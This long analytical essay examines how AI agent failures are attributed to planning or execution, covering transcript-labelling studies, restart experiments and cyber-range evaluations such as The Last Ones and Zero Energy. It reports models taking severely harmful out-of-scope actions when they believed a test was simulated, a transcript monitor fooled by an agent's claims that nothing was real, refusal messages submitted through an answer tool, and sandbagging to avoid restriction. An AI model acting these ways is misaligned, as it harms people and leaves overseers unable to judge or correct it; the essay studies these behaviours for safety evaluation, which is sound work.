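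Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had written that their surroundings were simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to take a severely harmful action after reaching it.

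Anthropic thinks its training may explain part of the difference. Many training exercises are simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5 also had less training on impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. A version trained from the same starting point with more of these tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released Mythos 5.

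An agent's stated beliefs can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. When Anthropic removed the agent's written reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor apparently missed so many actions the first time because the agent repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated.

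A model in a simulated test is correct when it writes that nothing around it is real, so its harmful actions may come from the bias that Anthropic found in the incidents or from a correct reading of clues that the evaluators left by accident. A more realistic simulation makes the second explanation less likely. But the evidence that agents disregarded in the original incidents was strong because it came from the real internet, and evaluators cannot safely repeat those conditions.

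## Classifying failures from transcripts

Anthropic tested its explanations of the cyber incidents by changing what an agent had read and running it again. Most researchers who study failure instead collect finished transcripts and have people or AI judges identify what went wrong. This takes less work and lets them cover thousands of runs, but what they count heavily affects whether they find that plans or execution fail more often.

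### Counting every mistake or only the first

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis tasks. People identified the mistaken steps, partly by checking labels from existing datasets. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had and led away from a solution. An AI judge then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software engineering and computer-use runs into ten families.

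Execution mistakes were more common than planning or reasoning mistakes, but they more often followed from earlier mistakes. Action faults, such as invalid commands and wrong settings, made up 45.1% of the mistakes. Planning faults made up 24.0%, and reasoning faults, which include false assumptions, made up 10.8%. The judge also recorded whether each mistake was fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. Only 35% of action faults were fresh, compared with 46% of planning faults and 69% of reasoning faults. The middle row of the table combines these shares.

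| Mistakes included | Action | Planning and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 35% |
| Fresh mistakes only | about 35% | about 41% |
| First mistake in each run | 24% | 46% |

The order reverses because one bad decision can lead to many failed commands. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug and then runs six commands that fail, that counts as one reasoning fault and six action faults.

The comparison also depends on where the boundaries between families are drawn. The action family includes repeating a failed command unchanged, which is partly a failure to change course. The "tool and environment" family (6.9%) includes assuming that a program is installed when it isn't, and the "metacognition" family (4.3%) includes recognising trouble but sticking to the same approach. Even with every mistake's label unchanged, adding those two families to planning and reasoning gives 46.0%, slightly more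 than the action family.

The first-mistake figures also leave out many failures. In 588 runs, or about 43% of those that failed, there was no single decisive mistake.

### What happens after a wrong step

In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When errors cluster in a transcript, the earlier ones may not have caused the later ones. Some models do become less accurate when they see their own errors, but errors can also cluster because some runs are harder than others. Suppose no step affects another, 95% of steps come from easy runs with a 1% error rate, and 5% come from hard runs with a 50% error rate. The error rate will be about 2% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one, because most wrong steps come from hard runs.

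Most streaks of wrong steps are short. If an agent in a software task has a 40.4% chance of following one wrong step with another, the average streak lasts 1.7 steps. The damage can last much longer, because an agent can take reasonable steps that build on an uncorrected error. In about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct by itself.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. In both fields, agents that noticed the mistake recovered at nearly the same rate as agents that didn't. Rahman and colleagues think software agents recover more often because failing tests show them what to fix, but the tasks in the two fields also differ in ways other than feedback. They describe the recovery findings as directional because the samples are smaller.

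### How categories decide the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks of increasing length. An AI judge sorted the failed runs into seven categories, which the researchers combined into two groups:

- The process group, with 72.5% of failures, covers problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors and accumulated errors.
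- The design group, with 27.5%, covers memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions.

Neither the design group nor the process group corresponds to strategy or execution. A plan built on a false assumption belongs in the design group, while a plan with its steps in the wrong order belongs in the process group. The process group also includes some failures caused by false beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a page has loaded and types into the old one is classified as making an environment error.

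The "planning error" category is even less helpful for separating the two, because it includes wrong actions taken under a sound plan, such as a command with a syntax error. It accounts for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures, 46.5% of Claude's, and about 57% overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning-related failures dominate long tasks, but we can't tell from their figures how often the plan itself was bad.

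The design of a task can also determine which label a failure gets. In the robot tasks, planning errors made up 94.9% of failures. The model wrote out all the movements in advance and the simulator carried them out, so the model had few other ways to fail.

Even the split between the two groups is uncertain. In the paper's appendix, the design group accounts for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's. No average of those figures can be as high as 27.5%, and the average weighted by number of failures is about 15%.

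Other studies divide failures by which agent made the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined teams of agents and found that those doing concrete work, such as browsing or editing code, were responsible for roughly half or more of the failures, and planners for 18–29%. But a browsing agent can still choose a bad way to search, so these figures don't show how many failures came from poor strategy rather than poor execution.

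The mix of tasks can also produce a striking percentage. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) studied a safety benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to make agents do something unsafe. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

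### Causes that are neither plan nor skill

The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The researchers gave the models code names. They read some failed transcripts by hand, then measured the length of every transcript and its mix of messages and tool calls. They also searched for key phrases and had another model scan a sample for signs that the agent had refused or given up.

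One model, B4, had an odd cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long, which made up around 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were refusals. B4 usually submitted these refusals through the answer tool, so the software treated each one as a wrong answer and let the run continue. B4 used that tool about 60,000 times across 710 attempts.

How much this distorts B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in any of its ten attempts. If B4 had refused at random in 30% of attempts, it would almost always have had several real tries at each task. But if it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, its score would not measure its ability on those tasks. The second possibility seems closer to the truth, because B4 ran hardly any commands on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

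Other models gave up less openly. In the scanned sample of unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. All three called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the tools worked. Two models from another developer barely used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to high.

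A judge that could label failures only as poor planning or poor execution would have to mislabel refusals, which are neither. An agent that gives up could have made a strategic misjudgment, refused without saying so, or reasonably stopped after trying everything it could. AISI did not test whether fixing these problems would have raised the scores, so the transcripts show that some results were unreliable but not how much they understated the agents' ability.

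### One run with three possible labels

An invented example shows why even careful judges can disagree. An agent has 20 steps to order name badges from a printing company's website. A folder contains a finished design that is 85 mm wide.

1. At step 2, the agent decides to make its own design, also 85 mm wide. This wastes several steps.
2. At step 9, it fills in the order form and types 58 mm by mistake.
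3. At step 10, it submits the order. The website rejects it because the width on the form does not match the file.
4. From step 11 to step 20, the agent assumes that the file is damaged. It exports the same design and submits it again five times without changing the form, then runs out of steps.

One judge could call this a planning failure because the agent wasted time on an unnecessary design. Another could call it an execution failure because the agent typed the wrong number. A third could call it a failure to recover because the agent kept a false belief after a clear error message.

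The first error is the decision to make a new design, and the most frequent is resubmitting the same order, which accounts for five of the seven errors. But using the finished design would not have prevented the typing mistake, and skipping one of the resubmissions would have changed nothing. Either correcting the width or reading the error message properly at step 11 would have saved the run.

The step identified as the failure therefore depends on the rule. Rahman and colleagues would probably choose step 9 as the first mistake, because the unnecessary design did not lead away from a solution. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory tasks, uses the earliest uncorrected error after which a run can no longer succeed. Under a strict reading, that is step 19, because until then the agent still had the two steps it needed to correct and submit the form.

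### How well judges agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. These are the values from Rahman and colleagues:

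| Question | Judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run contain a mistake? | Two people | 0.77 |
| Which step is the first mistake? | Two people | 0.73 |
| Which family does the mistake belong to? | Two AI judges | 0.66 |
| Is it fresh or a consequence of an earlier mistake? | Two AI judges | 0.64 |
| Which exact category does it belong to? | Two AI judges | 0.30 |

The researchers sensibly draw no conclusions from the exact categories. The agreement on families is also somewhat less reassuring because both AI judges were Gemini models and may make the same errors. For the science runs, the people saw an AI judge's suggestions while they worked, which could have increased their agreement with each other.

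In the study by Wang and colleagues, two people labeled 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement between an AI judge and one person was higher, at 0.84. The judge could therefore reproduce one person's labels, but another expert might have chosen different ones. Forty runs are also too few to check the rarer categories, because a cause responsible for 2% of failures would appear about once.

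AI judges are much worse at finding the first mistake than at sorting mistakes that people have already found. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. About half of the best judges' answers were within three steps of the mistake. A small model trained on human labels did better than the large ones, so such training can improve this skill.

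Judges also differ in how readily they flag runs as failures. In software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, while Opus 4.6 flagged 32%. However, about 39% of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged were correct.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best methods identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time on an older benchmark called Who&When. Some of their disagreement with the human labels may come from subjectivity in the labels themselves. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, instructed its human annotators to "allow for some subjectivity" and to settle uncertain cases by discussion and vote. The AI judges on the National Research Council's panels often disagreed as well.

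### Restarting from the suspected step

A label is more convincing if correcting the suspected error changes the result. *DoVer* (2025) tests each diagnosis this way. Researchers save the agent's environment just before the suspected step, make one correction and let the agent continue. They also need to restart the agent with its original action for comparison, because an agent's choices vary and a second attempt may succeed by luck.

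Here is what such a test might find for the badge order, with 20 restarts in each case:

| Restart from | Correction | Successes with original action | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Use the finished design | 15 | 16 |
| Step 9 | Type the right width | 2 | 17 |
| Step 11 | Reread the error message | 2 | 16 |

The agent usually succeeds after restarting from step 2, even with its own design, because it seldom mistypes the width. Without the comparison, 16 successes out of 20 would suggest that the decision at step 2 caused the failure. The typing mistake and the misread message both mattered, since correcting either one makes most runs succeed. Correcting the misreading may be more useful in general, because an agent that reads error messages correctly can recover from many kinds of mistake.

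*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If unchanged restarts succeed 20% of the time, five replacements that don't help still have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by pairing each changed action with a restart that keeps the original action.

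The restart must also recreate the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. They differed because the saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final grade was always the same, so a researcher who checked only the grades would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured how much such differences would affect an agent.

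An error may also have changed the agent's environment. If an agent deletes a file because of a false belief, correcting the belief does not bring the file back. Evaluators can correct the belief and restart the run from after the deletion to test whether the agent can recover. To test whether the false belief caused the whole failure, they need to restart from before the deletion.

Few researchers run such tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found a single paper that restored a saved state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Many systems don't save the states these tests need, and *DoVer* reports that adding this ability takes considerable engineering.

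### Comparing successful and failed runs

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for causes of failure without restarting any runs. In the Toolathlon benchmark, 22 models attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times each. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and also failed at least once. That is 64% of the pairs in which the model ever succeeded. Because the model and task are the same within a pair, neither can explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

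Lee defined the usual set of tools for each task as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the usual set, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the set combined. If the usual set has three tools and an agent uses one of them plus one other, it scores 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. After an agent used an unusual tool, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use another one next. Lee concluded that agents gradually drift from the usual path and that this drift causes failure.

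The argument assumes that the randomness in a model's choices is unrelated to whether a run was going to succeed. That is plausible, but it only makes the runs comparable at the start. Runs were not assigned to use unusual tools, and an agent may try other tools because a command has already failed. In that case, the failure caused the drift rather than the other way around.

The timing fits this explanation, because successful and failed runs had similar scores through the first half and diverged clearly only near the end. In Lee's example, the usual tools fetch some data, write a file and declare the task finished. An agent that fails before the end won't use the last two, whatever went wrong. Lee's adjustment for run length doesn't remove this problem, and Lee acknowledges that something unobserved could affect both the choice of tools and success.

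The score also misses most execution errors. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file with the right tool gets full credit. This could help explain why Lee found no early turning point while Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in most failed runs.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes the new runs use the usual tools as often as successful runs do. An ordinary fresh attempt might provide about half the gain, since the average success rate across these mixed pairs is already about 49%. Lee proposes an experiment to separate the effect of tool use from that of a fresh attempt, by splitting runs at that point and steering only some of them back towards the usual tools.

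### Failing on purpose

A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might choose a hopeless plan or mistype a command because it expects its developer to restrict or retrain it if it shows a dangerous skill. The transcript might look just like an unintentional failure, so a judge could label the error correctly and still underestimate the model's ability.

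None of the four large transcript studies reports a test for whether a model failed on purpose. Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked success, but their 88 categories do not include deliberate failure. A model's written reasoning might reveal its intention, but AISI's scans did not cover it, and some of Rahman and colleagues' software transcripts did not include any. A model could also leave its intention out of its reasoning.

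Correcting a mistake and restarting the run gives some evidence about whether the failure was deliberate. If an agent that is trying to succeed fails because of one typing mistake, correcting it should usually lead to success. An agent that fails deliberately can make another mistake later. Repeated failures at different steps, especially steps the model completes easily in harmless tasks, are therefore a reason for suspicion. But an agent with several real weaknesses would produce similar results, and the dangerous task may be harder than the harmless ones.

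Evaluators can learn more by changing the model's reason to fail while keeping the task the same. They could tell some copies that a high score will lead to restrictions and others that it will have no consequences. Poor planning or execution would not easily explain a large difference in success between the two groups. No difference would be weaker evidence, because the model might not believe what it was told. Further training on successful examples could also bring out a skill that the model had been withholding, but evaluators would have to show that the training had not taught the skill.

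Deliberate failure seems unlikely to explain much of the data on ordinary software and office tasks, where a model has little obvious reason to hide its ability. It is a more serious possibility in tests of dangerous capabilities, because the results can affect whether and how a company releases the model.

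## Whether better judgment would quickly release existing ability

An agent that fails on purpose already has the skill it hides. An agent with poor judgment may also have more skill than its results show, even though it is trying to succeed. The argument that this latent ability could suddenly become dangerous has four steps:

1. The agent can do each part of a dangerous task when evaluators test the parts separately.
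2. It fails the whole task because its plans are unsound.
3. Its planning can improve without any improvement in its execution.
4. Its success rate on the whole task could therefore rise abruptly, and tests of the parts would give no warning.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit the first step. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved all 22 medium and hard tasks in a suite of single challenges at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios. These results do not establish the second step, because the model could have failed the other four scenarios for reasons unrelated to its plans.

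If the chance of success is the chance of a sound plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out, then at a fixed level of execution skill, each percentage point increase in the share of sound plans raises success by the same amount. Success would therefore rise "abruptly" only if the share of sound plans did too.

Better judgment can quickly release existing ability when a plan depends on many decisions. Suppose an attack needs ten sound decisions and the agent carries out a sound plan 80% of the time. If it gets each decision right 75% of the time, it succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 48% of runs. The same can happen when one false assumption ruins every run, since correcting it could take the agent from never succeeding to succeeding as often as its execution allows.

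### Five ways judgment could improve

The ways to improve an agent's judgment differ in who can carry them out and in whether the developer would normally test the improved agent before anyone uses it.

| Route | Who could take it | Would the developer normally test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The developer | Yes |
| Further training of the same model | The developer, or anyone if the trained parameters are public | Only if the developer does the training |
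| A better scaffold | Anyone who can program an agent | Only if the developer builds it |
| More computing per attempt | Anyone who can pay | Only up to the limits of its own tests |
| A person who supplies the strategy | Anyone with the expertise | Only if the tests include such help |

The last route is the fastest because the model does not have to change. In the Canadian tests, two models completed an attack only when they used an expert's subtasks instead of their own. A person who can plan an attack may need an agent less, but many less skilled users, or many agents running at once, could follow one expert's plan.

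More computing is almost as quick to obtain. In the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular raised the limits on how long agents could work. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

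Older models gained less from the larger token budgets. According to AISI, many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. The researchers could not say exactly how much the scaffold contributed. But models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens, which suggests that this ability depends on the model.

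Better judgment can therefore make extra computing more useful, because an agent that recognises a dead end can use the additional tokens on something else instead of wasting them. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measured the combined effect of judgment and computing by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models.

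More computing alone does not produce a sudden jump, however. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend held, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. An attacker could buy the first gain in a day, but each attempt at the larger budget would cost 25 times as much.

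### Why the gain might be small or slow

An agent may fail when it has to use component skills one after another, and "solved at least once" is a generous standard for each skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates for the same kind of tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 94% on network attack simulations and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

An agent that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would complete eight steps in a row only 27% of the time, which is also Sol's average score on the long scenarios in the same report. Irregular does not say how many steps those scenarios have, so the match proves nothing about them. But the calculation shows that ordinary execution errors could account for a large gap between short and long tasks. A better plan would not close such a gap unless it avoided the unreliable steps.

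Judgment may also be slow to train because agents get little feedback about it. An agent can follow a hopeless route for hours while every command works. AISI found that more computing helps most where agents can check their own work, as in code and cybersecurity, and suggests that it may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The research agents that abandoned good ideas after weak tests had a similar problem, because they got no feedback showing that the ideas were good.

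When feedback is scarce, training might achieve almost nothing for a long time and then work quickly. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only when it completes a whole task. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, the developer needs about 1,000 runs to get one success for it to learn from. Once it succeeds in one run out of ten, about ten runs are enough. A period of slow improvement is therefore weak evidence that judgment will keep improving slowly.

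If judgment improves, execution may become the next limit. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both network attack simulations and vulnerability tasks, but only 52% on evasion, which includes avoiding detection by security software. Sol scored 51% on evasion. Suppose an attack on a monitored network required an agent to evade detection twice, with a 52% chance each time. Even with a perfect plan, the agent would succeed only 27% of the time.

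This limit protects only some targets. An agent with better judgment would tend to choose poorly monitored networks or routes that need less evasion. The reply is therefore strongest when the attacker has to reach a particular well-defended target.

### The Last Ones

If the argument is right, models should go from rarely succeeding in long attack tests to succeeding often. AISI's cyber ranges are well suited to testing this because each one requires an agent to plan and carry out a complete attack.

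"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its 32 steps would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find, and no defenders respond to the attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

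The average number of steps completed rose much less sharply than the share of complete runs, which went from none to three in ten. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A test that counts only complete attacks does not show this progress until a model is close to finishing.

The averages also suggest that a few difficult points partway through the network may have decided most runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus. If every step had been equally difficult, a model that finished 30% of its runs would have completed only about 12 steps in an average failed run. Ten runs are too few to be sure that such points exist, and even if they do, each could be a hard decision or a hard piece of technical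 work.

The size of the token budget also mattered. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that no model could complete the whole attack.

Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in parts of the range that used ordinary office IT, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

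The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. The first checkpoint may already have had the industrial skills and lacked only a way through the IT sections, or the newer one may have improved at both.

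There is some evidence that technical skill improved. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much better at developing exploits. If these are the two checkpoints that AISI tested, better judgment probably does not explain the whole gain. Epoch also notes that the models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which could hide the difference. If component tests leave little room for improvement, a gain in technical skill can look like a gain in planning.

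### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run:

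| Model | Networks solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Sol in July, so the best result on this range went from no successes to complete success between models released only months apart. We would expect such a jump if the argument from latent ability is right.

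But a jump between models does not show which skill improved. The newer models might have chosen better routes, written better exploits, kept better track of what they had found, or done all three. Sol's score of zero does not show where it stopped or why, nor does it show that Sol lacked the ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI noted Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

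AISI's description of the successful runs suggests that both strategy and execution mattered. The Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Building a working tool takes execution skill. Testing a hypothesis before relying on it shows good judgment about world assumptions, and it also gives an agent some of the feedback that planning usually lacks.

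Irregular's comparison of Sol and GPT-6 Astra provides more evidence about technical skill. One of its suites, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. To do this, Astra had to choose well where to look, but it also had to write working exploits.

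On Irregular's long scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59%. If each scenario had eight equally difficult steps, raising accuracy per step from 85% to about 94% would produce that gain without better planning, but better planning could also produce it at the same accuracy. The single-task scores are not enough to tell which caused the gain, because Astra reached the maximum on two of the three groups of tasks and still failed the long scenarios about 41% of the time on average.

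Some features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real attack. Nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models could do on this network without safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that they do not show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. That will distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards, but an agent needs both judgment and technical skill for each.

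Evaluators could learn more by exchanging the models' roles. They could give Sol the route that Astra had found, without the commands, and see whether Sol could follow it. They could also let Astra choose each step while Sol carried it out, and then reverse the roles. If Sol succeeded with Astra's choices, much of the jump would have come from judgment. If Sol still failed, Astra's route might have required skills that Sol lacked, so evaluators would also need to try a route suited to Sol.

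### Gains without a new model

The same question arises when a model stays the same and something around it changes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such changes, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. It compares them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the changes were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a change required extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original.

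These estimates came from particular benchmarks, and the gains from several changes do not simply add up when the changes are combined. Some of the changes also improve execution rather than judgment. A calculator, for example, helps a model do arithmetic whatever plan it follows. Still, the estimates show that a user or developer can sometimes make a large improvement cheaply, soon after evaluators have finished testing.

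In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether a little training could bring out an ability they knew was present. For their paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, they trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then trained the models further without the password. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the hidden skill fully, and training on one kind of task sometimes restored skills on others. When the researchers had no such examples and could only score the models' answers, training often still worked but was less reliable.

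This is good evidence that light training can release a complete skill that a model is not using, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for judgment in long attacks. The locked models had performed well before the researchers trained them to underperform, so the light training only had to restore that earlier behaviour. An agent that has never managed a long attack may not have sound judgment to restore. Good examples of long attacks are also much harder to obtain than good answers to short problems.

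A closer parallel would be an agent that shows good judgment in one setting but not in another. For example, when its research tasks had a clear score, Opus 4.8 chose experiments almost as well as the best experts, but it gave up on good ideas too early when working on open questions. Light training might teach such an agent to apply habits it already has, such as repeating a weak test before rejecting an idea. An agent that lacks these habits in every setting would have to learn them through training.

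More recent results suggest that a model can still improve greatly without getting a new name. The later of two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed a range that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading models can do. AISI did not report how much training separated the two checkpoints, so the result does not show that a small amount was enough. AISI's simple scaffold also leaves room for improvement, and METR's earlier switch to the Triframe scaffold showed how much a better scaffold can help a weaker model.

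### Margins and repeated tests

Safety frameworks are companies' policies on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. They usually allow for a model's improvement after testing by setting a warning level below the dangerous one and by requiring further tests after a certain amount of progress or time.

Two early frameworks measured progress partly in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase, and also every three months, to catch gains from extra training and better tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in extra training. Both companies have since revised their policies.

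The figures from Davidson and colleagues show why a testing schedule based on training compute alone is not enough. If a new scaffold improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it can add more ability than the model would gain over the whole fourfold interval between tests, without triggering the next test. Testing every three months partly covers this gap, but a user can try a new scaffold the day it comes out, and an expert can supply a plan the day the company releases the model.

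A safety margin in the success rate can also fail if better planning would sharply raise that rate. Suppose a company considers an attack dangerous if an agent succeeds 50% of the time and sets its warning level at 20%. An agent that succeeds 4% of the time seems safely below both levels. But if it would succeed 70% of the time with a sound plan, one improvement in planning could take it past both before the next test. To choose a sensible margin, the company needs to know how often the agent succeeds when given a sound plan.

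Combining strategy and execution in one threshold makes it harder to see whether better judgment would quickly release a model's existing ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets when given only a high-level goal. A model that can only devise such attacks and one that can only carry them out would both fall short of the second criterion, although they might need very different amounts of help to meet it.

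It is reasonable to define the dangerous level this way, because completed attacks cause the harm. AISI said that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating for the Astra models, and testing the whole attack was the most direct way to reach that conclusion. But when a model fails, a company also needs to know what the model lacks.

Repeated tests should cover the version that people will use. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and versions of a model can differ substantially, as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview already had from the earlier one. A new scaffold from the developer, a large fall in token prices or a public toolkit such as Incalmo would also be good reasons to repeat a test, even if the model has not changed.

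### What an evaluator could report

An evaluator could report three success rates for the same task: the agent's own, its rate with a sound plan supplied, and its rate with execution supplied. Here are invented results for three agents:

| Agent | Unaided | Plan supplied | Execution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 70% | 6% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 70% |
| C | 4% | 20% | 20% |

All three would get the same score in an ordinary test. Better judgment could quickly make agent A dangerous, because agent A usually succeeds once it has a sound plan. Better judgment would barely help agent B, which already plans well but cannot do the technical work. Agent C could improve fivefold through better judgment alone, but would then need better execution to score above 20%.

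Evaluators can also use the three rates to check the experiment. If planning and execution are independent, the success rate with a plan multiplied by the rate with execution supplied should equal the unaided rate, as it does in each row of the table. If an agent scored 4% unaided, 70% with a plan and 50% with execution supplied, the product would be 35%, and evaluators would have reason to suspect that the plan had revealed useful facts or that the software had made some of the strategic decisions. A fourth test with both kinds of help would show whether the task works, since an agent with a sound plan and reliable execution should nearly always succeed.

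Small samples could make these comparisons misleading, since an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in twenty. Evaluators should therefore report the number of runs and the uncertainty in each rate. They should also say who wrote the plan and how detailed it was, but they need not publish the plan, because it could help an attacker.

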